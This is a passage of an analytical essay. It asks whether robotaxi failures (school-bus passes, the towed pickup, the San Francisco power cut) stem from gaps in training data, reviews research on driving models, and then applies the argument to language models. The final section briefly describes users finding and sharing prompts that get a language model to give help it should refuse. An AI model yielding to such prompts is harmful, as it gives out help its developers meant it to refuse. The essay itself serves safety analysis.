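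Missing data is a more likely explanation for two collisions in Phoenix in December 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards, at an angle across two lanes, when two Waymo cars hit the pickup a few minutes apart. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled the software in February 2024 because it might inaccurately predict the movement of a towed vehicle.

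Waymo blamed the persistent mismatch between the directions in which the two trucks pointed. Trucks in ordinary traffic go roughly where they point, and a network trained on such traffic may learn to expect this. That explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because Waymo has not published how many towed vehicles its data contained. More data was one possible remedy. Another was a rule that an object will probably keep moving for the next second as it has been moving, which would have predicted the pickup's path.

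The robotaxi described earlier, which lost track of a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, belonged to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise commissioned a report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found that the software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car therefore pulled over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet, instead of staying where it was.

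A person on the ground against the front of a car must be very rare in recorded driving, so missing data may explain why the software lost track of the pedestrian. It doesn't explain why Cruise let the car move off after a collision without checking that nobody was underneath. In a 2024 analysis, Koopman also criticised the car for not responding before the impact, when another car hit the pedestrian in the next lane.

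The police-signal case happened on 8 May 2026, at an intersection where officers were directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the events based on Waymo's recall filing. An officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, the intersection appeared clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Reuters, in The Straits Times, also reported that the car followed the officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer.

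Traffic direction by hand was not new to Waymo's software; Waymo (2024) counted obeying a crossing guard among the common scenarios its cars could handle. The car apparently stopped following an instruction once it could no longer see the person who had given it. Longer recordings in which officers disappear and return might help, as might a rule that a signal to stop stays in force until someone cancels it. The software in Tempe and San Francisco had also lost, or stopped using, information it already had about a person.

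Hogan argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the deeper problem is that driving is social behaviour and not just a matter of rules. He asks what a car should do if someone who isn't an officer waves it through a red light, and expects companies to solve endless such cases "recall by recall". Such cases are a good example of an open world, but the collision in May began with an ordinary hand signal that the car had obeyed.

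### A city full of dark traffic lights

The failures of Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power cut on 20 December 2025 are harder to attribute to missing data. Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. Yoshida writes that the cars were not trained for a citywide outage. That may be true, but they were prepared for the dark lights that each of them met. Sometimes a car sends remote staff a request to confirm that it may go. The outage caused a surge in these requests, and the answers took too long.

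Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose 20 remote assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 40 a minute. Waits are short when 30 requests arrive per minute, but when 60 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting and a new request takes five minutes to reach an assistant. This can happen even when every car and every assistant is doing what the company intended.

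In its filing with the CPUC, the California commission that regulates robotaxi services, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area during the peak of the outage. In over 96% of them, the car resumed driving by itself. Staff had to retrieve the other cars, at most 63. Not all of the stops were related to crossing intersections.

More training data could have helped indirectly, because a car that recognizes a dark traffic light with more confidence needs to request confirmation less often. But Waymo could instead have hired more assistants, or stopped requiring confirmation once it knew the power was out. Collecting pictures of dark traffic lights one at a time would not have revealed the queue, but a rehearsal of the kind Koopman proposes might have.

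### Why cars drove past stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until the lights are off and the arm is folded back. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street and passed in front of a bus stopped this way. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools recorded another six. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a letter from the Austin district describing one case in which the car drove on while a student who had crossed in front of it was still in the road.

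Waymo's cars have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car would correctly slow or stop for a school bus, but its software would then sometimes calculate that the car was in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would drive on to make room. Waymo's explanation does not involve any failure to recognize school buses, which are among the most recognizable vehicles on American roads.

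These features already existed, but according to Waymo, the behaviour appeared only with the software release of 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do, and the new predictions triggered the existing features at the wrong time. Waymo identified its first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it while the stop arm was still out.

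If this account is right, the first violations are poor evidence of missing training data. The previous release did not show the fault, and nothing in Waymo's account suggests that the company had since removed school buses from its data. The gap was more likely in the tests before release. If the new software wrongly passed one stopped bus in 1,000, engineers would have needed about 3,000 test encounters for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once (the "rule of three"). Waymo has not published how many encounters it tested. The release also came at the end of the summer holidays, when recent recordings would have contained few school buses, though Waymo does not mention this.

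Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and changed the software to prioritise staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of the way. The company installed the change across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to the behaviour. The last citation was for an event on 14 November.

### Violations after the fix

In a memo of 20 November, the Austin district complained of five more violations since Waymo's letter of 5 November. Some of these may have involved cars still waiting for the update. That delay can't explain the violation on 12 January 2026, which brought the district's count to 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

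That violation also seems to have had a different cause. The NTSB found that the car stopped and asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms, one of six vehicles to pass the bus. In the fault that Waymo had repaired, the software recognized that the bus required a stop but moved the car to get out of what it had classified as the bus's way. Here the software was uncertain whether the signals were active, stopped the car anyway, and received a wrong answer. More data on bus lights might have made the question unnecessary, but stopping to ask is what a cautious designer would want the car to do when its software is uncertain.

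In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour session. A Waymo statement in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* describes the session as collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions". Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed.

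This episode is weak evidence for the argument Koopman bases on it, that training meant to fix an edge case may not work. Koopman cites a March 2026 report in *Wired* whose headline states that the district's help had failed. But School Transportation News quoted Hafezizadeh in January, perhaps before Waymo had trained any software on the new recordings. Pictures of flashing lights would also not help a car that had already detected the lights but misjudged whether it was in the way, or one that received a wrong answer from Michigan. The recordings also came from a parking lot, where the surroundings probably didn't resemble a busy street at eight in the morning.

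The NTSB is also investigating a violation on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the repair was adequate, because most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo finished installing the repair. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

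The repair may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it, because the period after it was about twice as long. From mid-September to 17 November is nine weeks, and from then to the end of March is another 19. If the incidents stopped when the citations did, and just over half came after the repair, the weekly rate fell by about half. If 80% came after it, the rate nearly doubled. School holidays and the growth of the fleet would change both figures. To tell which is closer, researchers would need NHTSA to publish the number of incidents and Waymo to publish the number of stopped school buses its cars passed or waited for.

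### Sorting the cases

The table treats the January violation separately from the earlier ones.

| Case | Did the car detect the condition? | Main cause, as far as known | Data that might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Yes, with changing labels | Software discarded her path, and the safety driver wasn't watching | People pushing bicycles |
| Cruise, 2023 | Yes, then lost track of her | Wrong type of collision, followed by pulling over | People on the ground close to the car |
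| Towed pickup, 2023 | Yes | Wrong prediction of its movement | Vehicles towed at an angle |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Yes | New release changed the predictions | Stopped buses in the tests before release |
| Power cut, 2025 | Usually, with requests for confirmation | Too many requests for remote staff | Dark traffic lights, or a rehearsed outage |
| School bus, January 2026 | Bus yes, signals uncertain | Wrong answer from remote staff | Bus lights in varied conditions |
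| Police officer, 2026 | Yes, until traffic hid the officer | Software did not keep to the instruction | Officers who disappear from view |

No case clearly shows that the condition was absent from the training data. The towed pickup and the pedestrian in front of the Cruise car are the most likely examples, because both conditions are rare and the software made mistakes that ordinary traffic would encourage. With the police officer and in its part of the Tempe crash, the software seems more likely to have misjudged things the data probably contained. A change introduced the first school-bus fault. The power cut, the January violation and much of the Tempe crash were failures of the wider operation. The flooded roads and freeway work zones discussed earlier aren't clear evidence either, because the car had detected the flood and NHTSA's recall report left open more than one cause for the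 work-zone failures.

Every row has an entry in the last column, which shows how easy it is to blame missing data. For almost any failure, one can describe recordings that might have prevented it, but this does not mean that their absence caused the failure.

### Whether every mistake is under-training

Koopman would reject this sorting, because he defines edge cases in a way that blames under-training for every mistake without an equipment defect. He expects objections, and thinks they are about whether the training can be improved. His definition is meant, for good reason, to counter companies that have used "edge case" as an excuse for embarrassing incidents, as if rare situations didn't count. Under his definition, a situation is an edge case for the car whenever the car was badly prepared for it, however common the situation is for people.

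Failures can't support the definition, because no failure could count against it. The definition becomes a claim about the world only if "under-trained" means something that could be false, such as that the car would have behaved correctly after training on more examples of the same condition.

The school-bus violations of autumn 2025 are hard to reconcile with that version. Koopman could reply that the new prediction method needed more examples of stopped buses than the old one did. That may well be true, but it would mean that being under-trained depends on the software as well as the data, so recordings that were enough in July can be too few in September after the software changes. This is consistent with sufficiency for purpose, but it does not show that the data lacked any listed condition or that their missing mass was large.

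Whether the definition applies to the Tempe crash also depends on what counts as an equipment defect. If Uber's rule for discarding earlier positions was a defect, the definition doesn't apply. If it wasn't, the mistake counts as under-training by that definition, even though the rule would have kept discarding positions no matter what the training data contained.

In his own account of remote assistance, Koopman explains failures differently. He attributes every incident in the news to one of four failures: the car doesn't ask for help in time, the assistant misunderstands the situation, the assistant lacks the time or the means to resolve it, or the assistant makes a mistake. The January school bus and the power cut fit this list well, and neither explanation depends on the car's training. But a car that makes any mistake on its own has also failed to ask for help in time, so nearly every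 incident can fit the list, just as it can fit the definition.

The testable version would lose support if engineers restored an older release without changing the data and the mistake disappeared, or if they added thousands of varied examples and the error rate on new encounters stayed the same. Koopman already suspects something like this, and asks in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* whether the repairs are hard because Waymo has switched to end-to-end learning, in which one network learns to go from sensor readings to driving decisions. If he is right, the trouble lies in how the network learns from examples as well as in which examples it has. He could still call the car under-trained, but the term would no longer imply that data was missing.

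### What a list of failures leaves out

Even a perfect classification of these cases would not show how dangerous missing data are, because it includes only failures. Suppose a fleet has 100 million encounters, of which 0.1% involve conditions absent from its training data. The cars mishandle one in 100 of those encounters and one in 100,000 of the rest, so an unfamiliar condition makes a failure 1,000 times more likely. The fleet would have 1,000 failures in unfamiliar conditions and 999 in familiar ones. Someone who studied only the failures would find data gaps in half of them and might conclude that gaps hardly matter.

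Readers can just as easily overestimate how often the cars fail in unfamiliar conditions. If the cars handled 99 out of 100 such conditions correctly, none of those 99 would appear in a recall report or on the news. Waymo did publish a count of successes for dark traffic lights, 7,000 of them, but this is unusual. Nobody outside the companies knows how often the cars responded correctly to towed vehicles, hidden officers or people on the ground.

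Public records of failures are also a biased sample. A recall usually follows a fault that has recurred in a recognizable form, such as a dozen citations for the same offence. In Koopman's hypothetical world of 100,000 kinds of unsafe surprise, a fleet that drives 220 million miles meets about 220 surprises, and there is about an 80% chance that no two are of the same kind. A regulator would then see 220 unrelated incidents and might find nothing to recall. Recalls therefore tend to leave out the failures that a heavy tail would produce, so the scarcity of such failures among these cases is weak evidence that they are scarce on the road.

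News coverage has a different bias, towards strange or alarming incidents. Detection also affects which failures are known. All 519 of the Austin district's school buses have cameras, which record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, nearly all by human drivers. No comparable system records how robotaxis respond to police officers or towed trucks.

### What companies would have to disclose

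To show whether a failure came from missing data, a company would have to publish how many examples of the condition involved were in its training and test data on the day of the failure. It would also need to define that condition without tailoring the definition to the incident. For the school buses, the count might cover stopped buses with the stop arm out, broken down by light pattern, time of day and direction of approach.

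The next requirement is a moment-by-moment log of what the car detected, predicted and planned to do. The NTSB published such a sequence for the Tempe crash, so people can still argue about that case in detail eight years later. Waymo's recall filings contain much less. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) mentions 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. Waymo attributed them to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the system responded, and did not report a cause in the form's field for it. The filing therefore doesn't show whether the cars detected the chains, let alone whether the training data lacked them.

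Experiments would be more informative than logs. Waymo could replay its recorded school bus encounters through the software releases from before and after August 2025 to check whether the change in prediction caused the fault. It could also test whether the Austin recordings helped by training two copies of the same software, one with those recordings and one without, and comparing them on buses neither was trained on. If the true error rates were 1% and 0.5%, about 4,700 test encounters for each copy would usually be enough to show the difference. A replay can show whether the software would have commanded the car to stay stopped, but not how other drivers would have reacted to a car that behaved differently.

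Companies would also have to report the failures they fixed without a recall and the encounters that went well. Koopman asks what other incidents Waymo has handled with quick fixes that the public never heard about. Monthly counts of the stopped school buses the cars encountered, and of those they passed illegally, would be enough to answer the question about NHTSA's "majority."

Some of this information may become public. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA's query is meant to "identify the causes" of the incidents that occurred after the repair. The NTSB's inquiry into the January violation should also produce a detailed report, which Koopman expected to take 12 to 24 months in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. Companies have commercial reasons to keep their training data private, but they could give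 the counts to a regulator in confidence and publish only the results of the replays.

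## Whether learned systems cope with conditions they were never shown

Even if companies published all their training data, nobody could tell from it how their cars behave in conditions the data don't cover. If the cars usually behave well in those conditions, the gaps matter much less. Ed Olson, who runs the self-driving company May Mobility, expects reasoning to make this possible. He told Tech Brew in 2026 that collecting edge cases doesn't work well because cars keep encountering new ones, while a 16-year-old fresh from driver's education can reason through situations they have never seen. Koopman agrees that collecting edge cases doesn't work well, but doubts that machine learning can supply the common sense needed to handle unfamiliar situations.

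### Driving models with general knowledge

The optimists' evidence comes mostly from vision-language models, neural networks trained on huge numbers of images and texts from the internet. Developers train such a model further on recorded driving to turn camera images into a path for the car. They hope its general knowledge will help it handle things missing from the driving data.

Waymo built a public test of how driving models handle unusual scenes. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe its 4,021 recordings, each 20 seconds long, of scenes such as animals on the road, cyclists losing control or a falling scooter. When they tried their selection method on 6.4 million miles of driving, software kept 0.1% of the miles and human reviewers cut that to 0.03%. For each test scene, trained raters used a scale of 0 to 10 to score three possible paths for the next five seconds. A model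 whose path stays close to a rated path gets that path's score, and the score falls as the model's path strays further, to a minimum of 4.

*Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) describes the model that came first in Waymo's 2025 challenge, with a score of 7.99. It also compares several versions of the model from before a final round of training, using the 479 scenes with public ratings.

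| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| General model with no driving data | 5.59 |
| Trained on ordinary driving in Japan | 7.74 |
| Trained on Waymo's unusual scenes | 7.95 |
| Trained on both, without written explanations | 7.94 |
| Trained on both, with written explanations | 8.12 |
| The same, but reasoning in words before each path | 8.08 |
| The path the recorded car took | 8.13 |

The Japanese result is the most impressive. That version learned to drive from 83 hours of recordings, all made in Japan, where traffic keeps left, and none of them Waymo's. It still closed 85% of the gap between the general model and the recorded car, so what it had learned carried over to another country, other cameras and much stranger scenes. But the conditions may not have been new to it. Japan has roadworks and cyclists too, and the general model may have been trained on pictures of almost anything before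 it was trained to drive.

The scoring is also lenient. A model that scored 9 in four scenes out of five and the minimum in the fifth would average 8. Xu and colleagues show a model getting the minimum for turning right where every rated path turned left. The raters also started each scene after the recorded car had begun to react, for instance by braking. The model receives the car's last four seconds of motion, so its input may contain part of the answer.

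### Reasoning in words before acting

Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model that writes a short explanation before it plans a path, for example that it will move right to avoid construction barriers. Nvidia trained it on 700,000 video segments, each labelled with a driving decision and its causes, and tested it in regions not covered by the training data.

In difficult scenes, the best of the model's six predicted paths was on average 0.868 metres from the path actually driven. A version that predicted paths without any explanation averaged 0.994 metres, so reasoning cut the error by about 12%, compared with only 5% in ordinary scenes. Optimists would expect this larger gain in harder scenes. However, a third version that named the manoeuvre without giving reasons averaged 0.928 metres, achieving about half of the improvement.

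Nvidia then let the model control a simulated car in 75 difficult scenes. The car left the road in 11% of them, compared with 17% for the version without explanations, and had close encounters with other road users in 3%, compared with 4%. The second difference amounts to about one scene and could easily be chance. The two versions scored about the same, at 0.87 and 0.86 km between events, when only close encounters for which the car was responsible were counted.

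A good explanation also doesn't guarantee that the car will act on it. When Nvidia rewarded the model only for its explanations, their average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the car's movement matched the explanation in 53% of cases, down from 62%. When Nvidia also rewarded the match, the figure rose to 85%. In the other 15%, the car did something different or the checking software could not interpret the explanation.

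Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning in words lets a model draw on data from very different sources. Rowe and colleagues' comparison points to a narrower benefit. Training on written explanations raised the score from 7.94 to 8.12, but writing them while driving lowered it slightly.

### More data and more computing

Another reason for optimism is that driving models improve predictably as developers make them larger. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 models at Waymo on a dataset of 447,000 hours of human driving. The models predict how the car and the road users around it will move. With *C* the amount of computing used in training, the lowest prediction error was close to

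*L*(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *L*∞,

where *b* is negative and *L*∞ is the error that would remain however much computing Waymo added. The models also drove in simulation, where a scene counted as failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The number of failures fell along a similar curve, again towards a constant.

That constant could have causes other than rare conditions. Baniodeh and colleagues mention several, including the unpredictability of traffic, repeated use of the same training data and information lost between perception and planning.

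These results are good evidence that larger models drive better on average, but little evidence about how they handle conditions they were never shown. The models received the positions, sizes and speeds of road users from separate perception software rather than working from camera images, so if that software failed to detect a mattress, a larger planning model would not help.

Other researchers have found that the benefits of more data level off sooner. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), a model trained to imitate drivers improved little in simulation after about 20,000 scenes. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that more data kept bringing predicted paths closer to human ones but did not improve the driving indefinitely. Waymo's researchers found that predicted paths and driving improved together. The studies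 used different models and simulators, so the plateaus may be peculiar to those set-ups.

### Driving without looking

In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how much one such model depends on its camera. On a standard test that compares predicted paths with recorded ones, its average error was 0.311 metres. When they removed the image, the error rose by only 7%, to 0.333 metres. The model still had the car's recent speed and motion, and in most traffic that is enough to predict the next three seconds.

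They then put the model in control of a car in a simulator that stages dangerous situations, such as a stationary vehicle in its path. The car collided in 76.6% of cases with clear images and in 79.3% with no images. When they replaced the images with random noise, the collision rate was 73.7%, but the car left the road more often than with clear images.

This was a single model with three billion parameters, and others may do better. The model failed on a common obstacle, a stationary car. Any driving dataset contains stationary cars, but probably few recordings in which one blocks the route and the driver has to avoid it at the last moment. The model's good score on recorded driving did not reveal this weakness.

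Developers of these models acknowledge the weakness. *CLAP* (2026) calls failures in rare situations the models' "well-known Achilles heel". It proposes correcting a model separately for each place where failures recur, such as a construction zone or a complicated intersection. This may work well, but only after someone has found where the failures occur.

Sceptics worry most about errors that a system makes with high confidence. Even a simple classifier with two labels can make them. Suppose it computes a score *z* proportional to an input's distance from the boundary between the labels, then reports the probability of the label on the input's side as 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). A typical training example with *z* = 2 gets 88%. An input three times as far from the boundary gets 99.8%, even if it is unlike anything in the training data. Large networks are more complicated, but they can make the same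 kind of mistake.

Koopman and Widen warn that perception systems can have trouble with yellow clothing. Koopman's team found this problem in an early system that had apparently not been trained in rain or in construction zones.

### A finite test of novelty

The obvious test is to run models on strange scenes, as Waymo does, but somebody has to find those scenes first, and the search also has gaps. Xu and colleagues sorted recordings into 11 categories using rules that rely on automatic labels for objects and their movements. These rules will tend to miss scenes where the labelling software overlooked the strange object. The researchers also had a language model search for particular unusual objects, but this finds only objects that somebody thought to ask for.

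Waymo's scenes are also much less rare than the conditions in Koopman's argument. At four million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would drive about 1,200 miles of this kind weekly. In Koopman's scenario, there are 100,000 kinds of surprise, and each occurs once per 100 billion miles. A given kind has about a one in 16,000 chance of appearing in 6.4 million miles of recordings.

If a model handled all 1,505 scenes in Waymo's official test set correctly, its failure rate on such scenes would be below 0.2% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. This assumes that future scenes come from the same mix, an assumption that is weakest when conditions are new.

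A test set also becomes less novel as people use it. *MindVLA-U1* (2026) used software to generate about 3.8 million questions and answers about clips from Waymo's collection for training. Even if the training material excluded the official test scenes, the model had extensive practice with the same categories of scene.

Such tests still have some value. A model that fails on Waymo's scenes will probably fail on stranger ones, and passing Waymo's test is some evidence of wider ability. The evidence is stronger when the testers choose conditions that the developers did not expect.

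### Scoring how familiar a scene is

A car could still be safe in conditions its training didn't cover if it detected them and then stopped or asked for help. *What Did I Learn?* (Braat, Buermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes detecting such conditions by checking how often the training data contain scenes like the current one.

First, they convert each scene into a graph, a set of points joined by labelled links. The points stand for the car, pieces of lane within 50 metres, pedestrian crossings and other road users. The links record, for instance, which lane leads into which and who is on each lane.

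They then search the graph for nine patterns, including driving on a straight road, approaching or crossing an intersection, entering a roundabout, approaching a pedestrian crossing, and having a vehicle ahead or behind. Most scenes contain several patterns, so each scene is described by a combination of them.

Next comes a count. If *c* training scenes have the same combination, and the developers consider *n* enough, the scene's coverage is *c*/*n*, up to a maximum of 1. A separate score for complexity, also between 0 and 1, averages three measures: the variety of things in the scene, the number of obstacles such as cones and barriers, and the demands of nearby traffic given its distance and the car's speed. The final score is

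competence = coverage × (1 − complexity).

Suppose 2,000 examples are enough and the training data contain 500 scenes with the current combination. Coverage is then 0.25. If complexity is 0.4, competence is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, and the car should be cautious. With 2,000 examples or more, competence would be 0.6.

Braat and colleagues trained a path-prediction network on about 179,000 scenes from Singapore and tested it in Boston. If the competence score works, errors should be larger where competence is low, but they were only slightly larger. The correlations between competence and four measures of error lay between −0.09 and −0.10, so the score accounted for about 1% of the variation in error. The share of predictions that ended more than two metres off even rose as competence went from very low to middling.

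Braat and colleagues point out that a low score doesn't have to mean a mistake. In one low-scoring scene, the network correctly predicted that the car would stay put behind a stationary vehicle. They also suspect that the graphs leave out things that affect the network, and they plan to add more patterns.

The omissions matter more when the score is high. None of the nine patterns includes stilts, so a scene with a person on stilts beside a straight road has the same combination of patterns as thousands of ordinary scenes and gets full coverage. One extra pedestrian hardly changes its complexity. On the road, the graph would also have to come from the car's own perception. If the detector missed the person on stilts, the graph would show an empty straight road, which is one of the most familiar scenes.

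### Knowing what one doesn't know

Other methods need no list of patterns. Developers can train several networks separately and treat disagreement between them as a warning, or measure how far an input lies from the training data. Disagreement gives no warning when the networks share a gap in their training data and make the same mistake. The measured distance depends on how the system represents camera images.

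This second difficulty is fundamental. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and a novelty detector that works from those features can't distinguish two images that share them. Training tends to preserve the differences that mattered in the examples and may lose others. If it never mattered in training whether a stop sign's pole was planted in the ground, the features may not record it. Neither the network nor the novelty detector could then distinguish a loose sign held by a road worker from an ordinary stop sign.

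A fallback for unfamiliar conditions depends on the system reliably detecting them, and nobody can prove in an open world that it will. A proof would have to cover every unfamiliar condition, and the developers have no complete list of those.

Defenders can reply that the detector only has to catch enough cases to make the remaining risk acceptable, and that features learned from a wide range of internet images should distinguish more conditions than features learned from driving alone. This is a fair reply, but the size of the benefit depends on which cases the detector misses.

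If a fleet has a million encounters a day and 1,000 involve unfamiliar conditions, the cars would mishandle ten of those 1,000. A detector that recognizes 90% of unfamiliar conditions misses 100 a day. If its misses were independent of the driving errors, about one of the ten mistakes would go undetected. But the driving network and the detector may both classify a strange object as ordinary, and then all ten could be among the 100 the detector misses.

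If the detector also flags 1% of familiar encounters, the fleet of 2,000 cars will stop or ask for help nearly 11,000 times a day, or between five and six times per car. Of those alarms, 92% will be false.

### Asking a person

In many unfamiliar situations, a robotaxi can request help from a remote assistant. Koopman sees this as the industry's tacit admission that its cars can't handle every edge case alone. He considers the help essential to safety, though companies tend to present it as optional advice. Each of his four explanations for incidents in the news corresponds to a requirement.

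- The car has to know when to ask. Koopman calls this a huge technical challenge that is far from solved.
- The assistant needs a true picture of the situation. The live video may not show whether a pedestrian on the ground was struck or merely tripped, or that the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back, so the assistant may have to review what happened earlier.
- The assistant needs enough time and control. Understanding a complex scene can take tens of seconds, and company policy may forbid moving the car remotely even when the assistant knows what it should do.
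- The system has to tolerate the assistant's mistakes. If a car asks about the colour of a traffic light and gets the wrong answer, it can't be expected to work out the right one before it drives into the intersection. Koopman therefore wants training, qualification and monitoring that keep dangerous errors rare.

The first requirement is the novelty problem again, so the objection still applies to remote assistance. But remote assistance reduces what the car has to learn. A car that detects only that something is wrong can leave the decision about what to do to a person, who can draw on a lifetime of experience outside driving.

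The four requirements also have to hold at the same time. If each held 99% of the time, independently of the others, help would work in 96% of the cases that needed it. The car's speed also limits what help can do. At 65 mph, a car covers about 290 metres in ten seconds, so an assistant can't prevent a collision with something the car detects at 75 metres. The car has to make itself safe before requesting help.

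Koopman also asks whether companies can operate with few enough assistants to make a profit. In the example above, 11,000 requests of 30 seconds each would take about 92 hours a day, which a dozen people could handle if the requests were spread evenly. During the San Francisco power cut, too many requests came at once for the assistants to keep up.

### Measuring first encounters

The most useful measurement would be how often a system makes a dangerous mistake when it first meets a condition absent from its training data. In the fleet just described, 100 million encounters would include 100,000 unfamiliar ones. Suppose the cars make about 1,000 mistakes in familiar conditions. If they fail in one first encounter in 1,000, unfamiliar conditions add only 100 mistakes, and Olson's optimism is largely justified. If they fail in one in ten, unfamiliar conditions add 10,000 mistakes and account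 for most of the risk.

A company could measure this with its own recordings. Whenever the fleet encountered something new, engineers would replay the encounter in simulation with software trained before that date. They would need to define in advance what counts as a new condition. They would also need to search the images used for the model's general training, because an object the fleet has never encountered, such as a disco ball, may already appear in thousands of internet images used to train the model.

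To show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate on conditions it was never shown is below 1%, testers would need about 300 first encounters without a failure. Each encounter should involve a different condition, since 300 encounters with people carrying umbrellas would test only one condition.

Engineers could learn more by training copies of the same model with zero, ten, 100 and 1,000 pictures of people on crutches, then repeating this for many other conditions. If the failure rate is low with no examples, the model generalizes well. If the rate falls steeply as examples are added, the model needs examples of the condition, and missing data are a serious danger.

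The fallback needs separate measurements. For every dangerous mistake, a company could record whether the car had requested help beforehand and how long the answer took. It could also add recorded situations with known answers to the assistants' ordinary work, to measure how often they are wrong when they don't know they are being tested.

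## The argument applied to general-purpose language models

General-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks that learn to continue text. A car's developers can at least say what the car is for, but people use the same language model to translate letters, write software, ask about symptoms and draft contracts. Companies also run these models as agents, which operate other software on a user's behalf.

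### No domain and no single purpose

A language model has no operational design domain for its data to cover, because its input can be any text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the units in which a model reads text, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible inputs of just 100 tokens. Most are gibberish, but nobody can list the rest, so there is no agreed list against which to check the data for list completeness. Sufficiency for purpose is also hard to apply. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires data to be judged against a system's intended purpose, which makes sense for a tool that sorts job applications but is difficult for a model that does anything with text. Probabilistic completeness is the easiest of these standards to apply, because developers can sample real conversations and estimate how often new kinds of conversation appear.

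Even that estimate is less useful when users deliberately look for unusual inputs. Suppose one prompt in 100 million gets a model to give help it should refuse. At a billion prompts a day, ordinary use produces ten such answers a day. If somebody finds one of these prompts by trial and error and posts it online, and 10,000 people try it the next day, the number of harmful answers rises about a thousandfold with no change to the model. By contrast, someone who wants to confuse a robotaxi has to stand in front of it, and affects only that car.

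The training data are also too large for anyone to inspect. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 76,000 years to read ten trillion words. A computer can search such a collection for a phrase, but somebody has to think of the phrase first. Developers therefore often can't tell whether a prompt describes something absent from the training data.

A language model can fail even when its training data contains the relevant knowledge. If a model explains how to make a weapon, for example, its data contained the chemistry but no example of refusing that request in that wording. Developers supply examples of refusals in a later stage, post-training, but the open-world argument applies to these too, because the examples are finite and people can phrase a forbidden request in endless ways.

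### False statements and facts seen once

A theorem links gaps in training data to one kind of error, the false statements of fact that researchers call hallucinations. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved that, under certain assumptions, a well-calibrated model must produce false statements at a rate close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. That share is the Good–Turing estimate, applied to facts instead of kinds of condition.

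A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated, in the sense used here, if the statements it generates with a given probability appear in ordinary text about that often on average. Pretraining, the first stage of training, tends to make a model calibrated because it rewards the model for predicting text well.

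Suppose that 20% of the facts in new text are absent from the training data. A calibrated model must then assign at least about 20% of its probability to statements absent from that data, because they occur that often. The data doesn't distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence about a named person who ate a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. Predicting such sentences is useful for a phone keyboard that suggests the next word, but a model that generates them as statements of fact is making things up.

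Let *h* be the rate of false statements, *N*₁/*n* the share of the *n* training facts that appear once, *M* the miscalibration (zero for a perfectly calibrated model), and *F*/*W* the ratio of true to false statements of the kind in question. With at least 99% probability,

*h* ≥ *N*₁/*n* − *M* − 300 *F*/*W* − 7/√*n*.

The proof assumes an unchanging world and training documents that are independent, free of errors and limited to one fact each. Kalai and Vempala expect messier data to make the problem worse. The most important assumption is that the facts are arbitrary, so that after training every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Facts about what people ate for lunch roughly fit this description, but arithmetic doesn't, because it follows rules that a model can learn. The theorem also doesn't explain why models invent references to books and articles, since most real references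 appear many times on the web and *N*₁/*n* should therefore be low.

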